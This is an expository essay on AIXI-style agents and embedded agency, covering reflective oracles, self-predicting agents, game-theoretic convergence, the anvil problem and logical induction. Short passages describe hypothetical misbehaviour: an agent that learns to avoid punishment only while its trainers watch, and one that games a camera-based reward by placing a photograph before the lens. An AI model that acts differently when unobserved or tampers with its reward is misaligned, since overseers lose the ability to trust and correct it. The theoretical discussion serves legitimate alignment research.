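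Catt and colleagues replace AIXI's planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture over policies and another over environments, and it learns from its past actions which policy it seems to be following. It then chooses the action with the highest expected return, assuming it will keep acting as the policy mixture predicts. In tests with context trees and Monte Carlo search, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

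The proof that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is in its policy class. Catt and colleagues leave open which interesting classes satisfy this. For environments, they point out that we can add the mixture to the class, which leaves the mixture unchanged because averaging it with itself has no effect. The same method does not work directly for the agent's policy. Adding that policy changes the mixture over policies, which can change the action that looks best, so the agent may no longer follow the policy we added.

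## Can a hypothesis class be built that contains its own agent?

Such a class exists if the agent and its worlds can all consult an oracle that may answer some questions at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) defined such oracles in *Reflective Oracles*. They answer questions about programs that may call the same oracle. A halting oracle is not enough, because the class of worlds that may consult it still excludes the agent that is optimal for that class. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same problem arises for prediction with any deterministic oracle.

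### A question with a random answer

A query consists of a machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. M is a program that can flip coins, call the oracle, and output 0 or 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0.

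If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Each call is an independent draw, so the probability of answering 1 on each query completely describes the oracle.

The standard test case is a machine L that refers to itself by quining. L queries the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

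- If 1 − x were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and L would never output 1.
- If 1 − x were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and L would always output 1.
- If x is one half, L outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and a random answer is allowed.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin flip. A deterministic oracle would have to give a fixed answer, which L would make false, and the diagonal argument depends on this. L still reverses every answer, but the query is about a probability, and reversing a fair coin flip leaves the probability at one half.

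The oracle's random answers can be biased. Suppose a machine queries the oracle ten times with the same question about itself and outputs 1 only if all ten answers are 0. The oracle must then answer 1 with probability of about 0.067, because this makes the probability of ten 0s in a row one half.

Some machines can run forever without producing an output. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is above 0.8. Wyeth and colleagues require the answers to switch at a single point q between those values. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.3 probability between the two outputs. With q = 0.6, it adds 0.1 to the probability of a 1 and 0.2 to the probability of a 0.

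### Why a reflective oracle exists

The two conditions are circular, because a machine's output depends on the oracle's answers and the answers depend on the machine's output. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that they have a solution. Imagine an infinite table that lists, for every query, the probability of the answer 1, and for every machine, the probability that it outputs 1. From any such table we can work out its permitted corrections:

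- The entry for a query (M, p) must be 1 if the old table puts M's probability above p, and 0 if it puts it below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
- The entry for a machine follows from its first step. If the machine flips a fair coin, its entry is the average of the old entries for the two states it could reach. If it calls the oracle, the old entry for that query gives the weights of the average. If it has stopped, its entry is its output.

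A table that is one of its own permitted corrections describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's 1952 infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires that every table have at least one correction, that any average of two corrections of a table also be a correction of that table, and that if a sequence of tables and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections be a correction of the limiting table. Without random answers, the only options at a tie would be 0 and 1, and their average would not be allowed, so the theorem would not apply.

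This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. For a finite set of queries whose machines query the oracle only about each other, Fallenstein and colleagues give a method that constructs a finite game and computes one of its Nash equilibria. Ten queries about machines that make at most three oracle calls each lead to a game with 70 players.

### How an agent chooses with one call

Suppose an agent has to choose between actions 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. Let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

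$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

The agent queries the oracle on whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes the answer as its action. If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the better action. E can simulate one outcome of each action and flip a coin with the corresponding bias, so it does not need to compute the expected utilities.

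When actions tie exactly, the oracle's answer determines which one the agent takes, so it avoids the difficulty that raises ordinary AIXI's upper bound by one level.

The simulated world may contain other agents that choose in the same way. In matching pennies, let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the two players show heads, where the first player wins if the coins match. The first player's machine E outputs "heads" with probability x₂, and the second player's does so with probability 1 − x₁. If x₂ were above one half, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and x₂ would be 0, a contradiction. Assuming that x₂ is below one half fails in the same way, which leaves x₁ = x₂ = 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although neither player is programmed to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind, which treat other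 players as ordinary parts of the world, always play a Nash equilibrium.

### A class that contains its mixture and its agent

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaced the ordinary programs in AIXI's hypothesis class with programs that may call a reflective oracle, in order to let an agent model an opponent as powerful as itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) then proved that the optimal agent for this class can run on the same kind of machine as its environments.

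An environment here is a machine that reads the history and the latest action and outputs the next percept bit by bit. If the machine sometimes hangs, the oracle divides the missing probability as described above. A program can find the resulting probability of a bit by binary search, using the oracle to locate the point where its answers switch. Twenty queries locate that point to within one part in a million. The search never runs the machine in question, so it finishes even if that machine would hang. Two agents can therefore query the oracle about each other without starting an endless chain of simulations.

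Every completed environment is a true measure, and a program can list them all because it doesn't have to check which machines hang. Neither of the earlier classes has both of these properties:

| Class | Can a program list it? | Are all members true measures? | Does it contain a universal member? | Does it contain every world that runs its optimal agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computable measures | No | Yes | No | No |
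| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Completed reflective environments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rest of the world is in the class |

The universal member takes some care. Let S(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the environments give to the percepts x, leaving out the actions for brevity. With simplicity weights, we can approximate S only from below, so the ratio S(xa)/S(x) may move in either direction, as it did for Solomonoff's prior. Wyeth and colleagues give a detailed construction, for strategies, that avoids this ratio, and the same idea works for environments. A machine Q obtains its own source code by quining. After x, it outputs a with probability S(xa)/ξ(x), where ξ is the oracle's completion of Q itself. The definition isn't circular, because ξ(x) depends only on what Q does after shorter histories. Q can approximate the numerator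 from below and the denominator to any accuracy, which is enough to sample from the ratio. Completion can only add probability, so

$$\xi(xa)=\xi(x)\,\xi(a\mid x)\;\ge\;\xi(x)\,\frac{S(xa)}{\xi(x)}=S(xa)$$

The completed measure ξ therefore dominates every environment in the class, and it belongs to the class because Q is one of the machines.

An optimal policy for ξ can use the same oracle. A program with the oracle can calculate ξ to any accuracy, and if the discount function is computable, it can also calculate the value of each action by looking far enough ahead. It then calls the oracle once to choose an action. We can call this agent reflective AIXI. Since it is a machine with access to the oracle, any world that runs a copy of it alongside other such machines is one too. Leike and colleagues prove this for every prior over the class that a program can approximate from below. They add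 that deterministic optimal policies also exist, but that machines with the oracle typically cannot compute them.

### An opponent inside the class

The class also contains an opponent N that checks which bit ξ assigns the higher probability and outputs the other one. A simplified calculation for pure prediction shows why N doesn't cause a contradiction.

Suppose N currently has weight 0.2, and the other hypotheses together give 1 a probability of 0.7 as the next bit. Whatever N does, ξ gives 1 a probability of at least 0.56, so N prints 0. This raises N's weight to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. Suppose the other hypotheses again give 1 a probability of 0.7. If N were certain to print 0, the forecast for 1 would now be only 0.38, so N would print 1. If N were certain to print 1, the forecast would be 0.84, so N would print 0. In the only consistent solution, N prints 1 with probability 0.26 and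 the forecast is exactly one half. As N's weight approaches one, N behaves more like a fair coin, for which one half is the right forecast.

The original proof relied on the opponent printing one definite sequence, but N gives no sequence probability 1. Estimating the forecast to within a few per cent and acting on the estimate would not help N. If this made N's output certain at every step, the output would be a definite sequence in the class, and ξ would learn it.

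A world can likewise run a copy of reflective AIXI and pay a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the copy's. But the copy makes its own calls to the oracle, so its random choices are independent of the agent's. When the copy chooses each of the two actions with probability one half, the agent's expected reward is one half, and no policy can do better.

### What the predictor gains

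If a predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, other hypotheses in the class can use it as a component. Kusum uses this to fix the failure on partial patterns, where Solomonoff's prior may never learn that each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it.

Let ν be a hypothesis that follows the copying rule at even positions and repeats ξ's own forecasts at odd ones. On any sequence that obeys the rule, ν and ξ differ only at the even positions, where ν gives the correct bit probability 1. Since ν is in the class, dominance gives

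$$\prod_{t\text{ even}}\frac{1}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}=\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;2^{\,k+C}$$

where k is the length of the rule's program in bits and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. The predictor's total log-loss on the even bits is at most k + C bits, even if an adversary chooses the odd ones. For a 100-bit rule, the plain errors add up to at most about 69 plus a constant. The best general bound known for the normalised prior grows exponentially with k.

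Kusum proves a similar bound on the expected squared error for computable rules that specify only a bit's probability or a range for it. Whether the normalised prior can learn such random patterns remains open.

The same method shows that ξ is calibrated on every sequence, including sequences outside its class. Suppose ξ's forecasts of about 0.7 came true only 60 per cent of the time. A hypothesis that replaced those forecasts with 0.6 and copied all the others would gain an average of about 0.03 bits on each replaced forecast. Over 10,000 such forecasts it would gain more than 300 bits, and its lead would eventually exceed the limit that dominance sets. The exact theorem uses weights that fall off gradually near the ends of a range of forecasts, and it applies when the total weight grows without limit. The theorem rules out one of the failures MIRI warns of for learners whose class omits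 the truth, although calibrated forecasts alone do not guarantee good actions.

### Approximating the oracle

Some reflective oracle is limit computable. To prove this, Leike and colleagues put all queries in a list and search a tree of finite tables:

1. A table at level k gives each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). At level 3 there are nine possible values for each of three queries, so there are 729 tables.
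2. A program checks each table by running the machines in those queries for k steps, with the table in place of the oracle. It counts only outputs that are certain at this precision, and rejects the table if they already violate the conditions.
3. It looks for an acceptable table at level k + 1 whose values are close to those at level k. If there is none, it backtracks.

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding its probabilities gives an acceptable table at every level, so the search can always continue. Each table has finitely many extensions, so the search revises each level finitely often. The tables that remain converge to a reflective oracle. No program can always determine when a table has become final, because the violation that eliminates it may appear much later.

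With this oracle, reflective AIXI's action probabilities are limit computable. For ordinary AIXI, the upper bound for an exactly optimal policy is Δ⁰₃.

No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could compute an oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, a machine could use that program, without calling the oracle, to estimate the probability for a query about its own output, and then output the opposite of the likelier answer. The machine's output would be certain, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, and an estimate within 1/3 would be accurate enough for the machine to contradict that answer. By a similar argument, no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Such a program would work with the limit-computable oracle, so a machine with access to that oracle could solve the halting problem, use the solution to compute the oracle's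 answers, and contradict them.

Reflective AIXI is also a different agent from the original. We can combine the search tree with a 1972 theorem by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare to show that, for any non-computable sequence, some branch of the tree gives a reflective oracle that does not help any machine to print it. Take the sequence of actions of an unrewarded ordinary AIXI. For some reflective oracles, the new class excludes every world that displays these actions, as the old class did. (This is a further derivation from the published theorems.)

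### Learning to play against equals

Reflective oracles provide the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. Earlier examples covered only small sets of strategies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, adding tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) to the strategies that defect after a certain step already puts the best response outside the set. With a shared reflective oracle, the set can include every computable strategy. What the players achieve depends on what they know:

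| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Optimally | A Nash equilibrium exists, even after histories that never occur |
| The repeated game only | Optimally, given their beliefs | Play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Optimally, given their beliefs | They may never reach an equilibrium |
| Neither | By Thompson sampling | Each strategy becomes nearly a best response |

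The second result covers games of the kind Kalai and Lehrer studied, with computable payoffs. Leike and colleagues had said that it follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem if every player knows the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues object that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of strategies, and they supply both the proof and the construction. They also argue that the players don't need to know how the others reason.

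They also find it surprising that such players can converge to an equilibrium with random moves, like that of matching pennies, because a Bayesian player always has an optimal strategy that is deterministic. The two facts are compatible because the deterministic strategies may not belong to the class.

Leike and colleagues give an example in which Bayesian players fail in an unknown game. Two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats the sequence α, α, β and wins two rounds in three. The other always plays α and wins the remaining third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each has a dogmatic prior, and their current rewards are good enough that neither ever departs from its pattern. Both priors give positive weight to the true environment, so having a grain of truth does not prevent this failure.

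Thompson sampling solves this problem because it keeps the agents exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. There are two conditions:

- A machine with the shared oracle can run the game and every agent's strategy.
- In every environment in the class, each agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero.

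Thompson sampling meets the second condition. With the limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit computable too, and they work in every computable game. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games with any finite number of actions.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and like Kalai and Lehrer's players, the agents may remain wrong about moves that nobody makes. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome, such as both players defecting forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

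### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, from Catt and colleagues, is an agent that predicts its own actions. The proof that it comes to match AIXI assumes that its policy class contains its own policy, a condition known as a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

The proof for Self-AIXI also requires the agent to be what Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". The expected gap between the optimal value and the value of the agent's policy must be only slightly larger after the action that makes it largest than after the agent's own action. With a discount constant of 0.99, it can be at most about one per cent larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic classes, but they have not proved it.

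Reflective AIXI's hypotheses still take the agent's actions as inputs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses hypotheses that each describe a whole universe, so the agent predicts its own behaviour along with everything else, including other agents. The hypothesis class contains all computable universes, and the paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that it also contains the universe the agents actually live in.

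Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If an agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the copy's would defect, because it gets more by defecting, whatever the copy does.

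A simplicity prior favours such correlations, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are. This is weaker than the paper's embedded equilibrium, which takes the true similarities into account.

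### What the agents have to share

There are many reflective oracles, and these results require all the agents to use the same one. Suppose two players each receive a reward of 1 if they show the same side of a coin. Both showing heads, both showing tails, and each choosing at random are all Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. If the players use different oracles, one may show heads while the other shows tails. The learning theorems also don't apply when agents use different oracles, because a machine that calls one oracle may have no equivalent among the machines that call another.

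A shared oracle therefore explains only part of why players reach the same equilibrium, because the Bayesian players in a known game still have to learn each other's strategies from experience. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their result makes Nash equilibria look natural only to the extent that a common oracle is natural.

Fallenstein and colleagues also have to assume that a machine with the agent's oracle can compute the laws of physics. If the laws of the actual world are computable without an oracle, no agent in that world has a reflective oracle, because the oracle's answers would not be computable. A real agent could only approximate the oracle, by stopping the search for it at some stage. That agent would be computable, so some computable worlds would run it and reward every action except the one it chooses.

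These agents also have no limits on computing time. They consider every possible future, and each call to the oracle takes one step. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, though they hope its limit computability will lead to practical methods. Fallenstein and colleagues more modestly suggest studying such agents to find out which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which from being part of the world.

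## Is incomputability the reason AIXI cannot reason about itself as part of the world?

Incomputability is only part of the reason. AIXI's hypothesis class leaves out worlds that must generate AIXI's own actions, and an agent at the right level of computability can avoid that problem. But AIXI also treats its choices as inputs that reach the world from outside, and a computable agent can make the same assumption. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that this assumption alone makes Solomonoff's theory a poor foundation for AI, even with unlimited computing power.

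### Naturalized induction

Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that includes the agent and its computation. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) compares it with the problem Solomonoff solved. Solomonoff specified which worlds the agent might face (all computable sequences), how to score its predictions, and how much weight to give each world. The ideal predictor follows from those choices.

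Soares considers all these choices open for an agent inside the world. Most programs do not contain the agent, so it would be odd to test the agent on them. Testing it only on programs that do contain it requires defining what it means for one program to run another as a part, which has been hard to do. Scoring is also harder, because an agent inside the world can build new sensors or make its surroundings more predictable, and it is unclear whether either should count as better prediction. A preference for simple worlds requires a measure of simplicity for whatever set of possible realities replaces the computable sequences.

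Bensinger's earlier post, *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, focuses on the link between the world and the agent's experience. AIXI has one fixed rule for this link, which is that it perceives a symbol exactly when the environment's program outputs it. A naturalized agent would have hypotheses about what the physical world is like and separate hypotheses, which Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses, about which physical events are its own perceptions and thoughts.

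The fixed rule does little harm to ordinary prediction. If an engineer gives a robot a new camera that reports colours in a different order, AIXI can keep its old model of the world and add a short routine that reorders the colours. But it cannot express the hypothesis that the computer under the camera produces AIXI's choices.

MIRI describes the same combination of physical hypotheses and bridges but isn't sure it is the right structure. Each hypothesis describes the world as if from outside, which is a strange viewpoint for an agent inside it.

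### Excess power and dualism

Two defects of AIXI are easy to confuse.

**Excess power** means that the agent needs more computation than the worlds in its hypothesis class can supply. AIXI has this problem because it is incomputable, but computable agents can have it too. As Soares notes, a Solomonoff predictor that considers only programs within a time limit exceeds that limit itself, so it assigns probability zero to its own existence.

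Dualism means the agent assumes its policy runs outside the world. As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but no event can overwrite the policy that chooses them.

Four agents show that either defect can occur without the other:

| | Takes its own actions as inputs from outside | Predicts its own actions as part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **More powerful than the worlds it considers** | AIXI | Joint AIXI |
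| **No more powerful than those worlds** | Reflective AIXI | The agent of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* |

Joint AIXI's policy is still too hard for any world in its class to compute. The worlds in reflective AIXI's class can run its policy, but they don't predict its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent designed to avoid both problems.

The table covers what each agent believes. An agent that predicts its own actions can still plan as if nothing could change how it chooses. Suppose a blow to the head would make an agent choose between α and β at random for the rest of its life, where α gives a reward of 1 and β gives 0. An agent that assumes it will take the best action at every future step assigns life after the blow a value of 1. An agent that averages over the actions it predicts it will take assigns it 1/2. Joint AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter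 define it, plans in the first way. They note that their methods also apply to a version that looks only one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does, and such a version could take the damage into account.

### The dropped anvil

The best-known example of AIXI's dualism is the anvil problem, which Bensinger credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, somebody with unlimited computing power runs AIXI exactly, gives it a robot arm and rewards it for scientific discoveries. AIXI picks up an anvil and drops it on its own computer to see what happens. The example assumes that a machine can compute AIXI, so incomputability cannot explain the failure.

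AIXI's usual hypothesis class includes programs that hang after any number of percepts. Bensinger's first argument, that AIXI cannot represent its own death because its hypotheses never end, therefore rests on a false premise about that class.

His better argument is based on simplicity. Suppose one program predicts all of AIXI's percepts so far and continues after the anvil falls. A second program makes the same predictions but stops when the anvil lands, which takes extra bits to specify. If it takes 20, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and no evidence from before the fall can change that ratio. Considering only these two hypotheses, AIXI will drop the anvil if it expects to learn something worth more than a millionth of the maximum reward.

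A reader of Bensinger's post replied with a case in which AIXI could learn the danger. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines that share data and are in different cities. Whenever an accident destroys one machine, AIXI stops receiving percepts from that city and can no longer act there. After a few accidents, the shortest program that fits the data will probably include a general rule about destroyed machines. An exception for the last machine would take extra bits, so AIXI's preference for shorter programs would favour caution.

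Another reader pointed out that small children would also die from such experiments if their parents didn't watch them. Any agent that learns by trial and error is at risk when one error is fatal. Bensinger agrees that a naturalized design would not be enough to keep an agent safe, and says that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI eventually formed a concept of death.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender of AIXI suggests using small punishments to teach it to avoid danger. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict when its trainers will punish it, which is different from learning what can destroy it. If its trainers have punished it near cliffs only while someone was watching, it has a reason to approach a cliff alone and see whether the punishments stop.

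He also describes how a person who sees a head injury change someone else's behaviour can infer what a similar injury would do to them. AIXI cannot make this inference. It can predict everything an injured human will do, but it has no hypothesis in which its own choices come from a similar physical object.

### Missing probability as death

Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter tried to give AIXI a concept of death in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They interpret a semimeasure's missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. The agent makes the same decisions as it would if death were a permanent move to a state where every reward is 0.

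Whether the agent avoids death then depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the agent receives 0.6 per step while alive and 0 once dead, it prefers to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, it receives −0.4 per step while alive but still 0 once dead, so it prefers to die. In a world that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change which policy is best.

Martin and colleagues also prove that the agent grows more confident of surviving as it gets older. Suppose one hypothesis gives a one per cent chance of death at every step and another gives none. After 1,000 steps, the weight of the first relative to the second has fallen by a factor of about 23,000. This confidence is reasonable for a danger that was present all along. It doesn't help the agent judge the danger of an anvil that has never fallen, because its survival so far has not changed the weight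 of a hypothesis on which only anvils are fatal.

A halting program is also a poor model of a machine breaking, because the rest of the world carries on when an anvil destroys a robot. Bensinger objects that a halting program predicts the end of everything, including AIXI, while a realistic hypothesis would describe the world without AIXI in it.

### Learning from harmless damage

A small change to AIXI could reduce the danger without removing the dualism. The change would be to what AIXI does after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. The definition of an optimal policy need not specify this behavior if such histories can't arise.

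Suppose engineers interfere with AIXI's computer for 100 steps, so that its calculation selects α but the machine outputs β. In the usual version, AIXI reads β in its record and treats it like any other action, so it learns what follows from β but nothing about the interference.

A modified AIXI could ignore the record and use its percepts to recalculate what it would have done. It would find that it chose α, while its camera showed its arm doing β. It would then give more weight to worlds in which a magnet near the computer changes the effect of its choices. A falling anvil would look like a stronger and possibly permanent form of the same interference.

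If the interference is computable, the modified agent handles it as well as AIXI could. It receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI would in a world whose laws include the interference, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains that world. The agent still never considers that the computer produces its choices. A real machine would also have to approximate both its original choices and the recalculated ones, and it might mistake a difference between the two approximations for interference.

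### The case for a different theory

Soares thinks that agents inside the world need their own theory, and he illustrates this with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take a single prize, or it can open the box and take all ten, but it can find the action that opens the box only by reversing a hash function, which takes a lot of calculation. A thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

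In AIXI's framework, rewards can depend on the agent's actions but not on how it computes those actions. In the Heating Up game, two programs that both take a single prize can receive different rewards because one did more computation. AIXItl runs all its candidate programs in every cycle, whatever the task. If that overheats it, it can learn to expect a reward of 0, but none of its actions can reduce the amount it computes. AIXItl is computable, so incomputability does not cause this failure.

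Soares also describes a problem that would remain even if AIXI had neither defect, because AIXI's goals are about its percepts. An agent rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces can do very well by putting a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens.

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency*, show that removing the boundary also creates a problem that AIXI does not have. A program can take either $5 or $10, and it knows its own source code. It searches for proofs about what each action would bring and takes the action that the proofs favour. If it finds no such proof, it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

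> If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

If the program found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. The program's logic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem a proof of the statement exists. If the program searches long enough, it can find this proof and take the $5.

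AIXI avoids this trap because every hypothesis specifies what would follow from each action, including actions that AIXI will not take. A theory without dualism needs another way to say what would happen if the agent acted differently. The universal prior partly provides this for joint AIXI. It assigns every action a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero when it conditions on an action. But the resulting predictions may still be unreasonable. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent goes left because it expects that if it went right, it would be insane and things would end badly.

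MIRI objects that AIXI succeeds by updating exactly over a class of hypotheses that contains the truth, while an agent inside the world also has problems of a different kind. For example, Bayesian updating compares how probable an observation is under each hypothesis, and an agent that can't calculate those probabilities doesn't know how much weight to give each hypothesis. MIRI does not object merely because nobody can run AIXI, and says that the theory it wants may be impossible to run too.

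### The case for extending AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter think researchers have neglected the most direct ways of extending AIXI. Others had usually assumed without proof that joint AIXI fails. The theorems about what it learns give mixed results.

They call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because it is limit computable, which nobody has proved for an exactly optimal AIXI. They acknowledge one serious limitation, which is that reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power. It is therefore unclear how it would treat self-improvement, since a faster processor would not help an agent that already calculates everything instantly.

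Bensinger's fictional defender makes another good argument, that any naturalized reasoner we could build is a program, so AIXI's class contains it as a predictor. If it predicts better than its rivals, AIXI will come to rely on it. Bensinger replies that for every such reasoner, there are simpler programs that match its predictions about the past but differ about what happens after the anvil falls.

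The defender is right that dominance limits repeated mistakes, but it doesn't prevent a fatal one. If the reasoner's program has 1,000 bits, AIXI's total log-loss on its percepts can exceed the reasoner's by at most about 1,000 bits. Suppose the reasoner is certain that the percepts will go blank after the anvil falls, and AIXI gives this a probability of one in a million. When they go blank, AIXI incurs about 20 bits of log-loss in one step, which is well within the limit, but it has no further chance to use what it has learned.

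### Does an ideal keep any content inside the world?

A reader commenting on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* doubts that either side can get what it wants. According to the comment, theories like Solomonoff's start with a set of practical strategies, such as all computable ones, and define the ideal as a rule that searches the whole set and follows the best one. The rule itself is usually not in the set.

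Any agent we can build is a single member of the set. If averaging over models or preferring simple ones is useful, and a program can do it, some member already does it. We therefore learn from the ideal only what an agent could gain by doing these things in a way that no program can. The reader says that calling a good program an approximation of the ideal is like saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult every possible player and weight their moves by past performance". The player may make similar moves without consulting anyone.

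One reply also used chess, where searching every possible game is impossible, but searching a few moves ahead and roughly evaluating the resulting position works well in practice. The critic answered that many methods approach the same ideal, so the ideal cannot explain why some do better than others when stopped early. The critic had made this point before with series for π. Ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.04, while the first term of one of Ramanujan's series gives 3.1415927.

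The critic is right that being computable in the limit does not make an approximation good. But context tree weighting calculates an exact Bayesian mixture over a limited class, and the dominance bound still holds for that mixture. The programmer still has to choose the class, and the ideal gives little guidance on that choice.

### Choosing a program from outside

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove the boundary completely. They start by placing the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can read and change them, while an outside device still runs the code. In their final version the environment runs the code as well. Here πₜ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ is the designers' probability distribution over how the world develops, and u is a utility function:

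$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Bigr]$$

The formula contains no separate actions or observations and does not maximize over what the agent does. The only choice is the initial program π₁, whose length in bits has a fixed limit. The optimal agent is the program with the highest value.

Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to detect and avoid them. The agent can die, and it gets only as much computation as the grid provides.

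By definition, the chosen program is the best one of its size according to ρ. A program that overheats in Soares's game would score badly. The definition also avoids the problem of self-reference, because the formula scores complete programs, and the best one reasons about itself only as much as that helps its score.

Orseau and Ring do not say how to find ρ, and they acknowledge that we know too little about our universe to supply it. Soares thinks their definition explains little about naturalized induction because it presupposes the designers' beliefs about the world. MIRI objects that the definition relies on a highly intelligent designer who considers reality from outside. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the definition seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

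The framework also rules out a universal learner. For any program, there is an environment that recognises its code, always gives it a reward of 0, and always gives every other program 1. The program cannot increase its reward by changing its actions, because the reward depends only on its code.

### Beliefs about one's own calculations

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016), gives an agent probabilities for mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved. According to MIRI, ordinary updating fails here because no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. If an agent starts from a computable prior and updates on each new proof, its beliefs may therefore oscillate forever.

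Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A ticket for a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the prices change every day. Traders are programs that run in polynomial time and buy and sell tickets at these prices. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

This condition implies that the prices converge to logically consistent limits. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the market also learns to give them high probabilities, often long before their proofs appear. It can learn about its own prices too. Suppose the nth statement in a series is "On day n, the price of this statement is below one half." If the price were clearly below one half, the statement would be true and worth buying. If the price were clearly above one half, the statement would be false and worth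 selling. The prices therefore approach one half, much as a reflective oracle answers a self-defeating question by flipping a fair coin.

A logical inductor is computable, although the known algorithm is extremely slow. As MIRI's critic notes, it takes longer to run than any of the traders it has to withstand. So an agent can be more powerful than its competitors and still form accurate beliefs about itself. Most of the guarantees hold only in the limit, with no practical bound on the time needed. The theory covers only beliefs, so an agent that uses it still needs a way to choose actions and to judge those it won't take.

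### Hypotheses that describe part of a world

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a way to learn when no complete hypothesis is true. A hypothesis here is a set of probability distributions, and it can leave open what the agent cannot predict. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit copies the one before it" leaves the odd-numbered bits open. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

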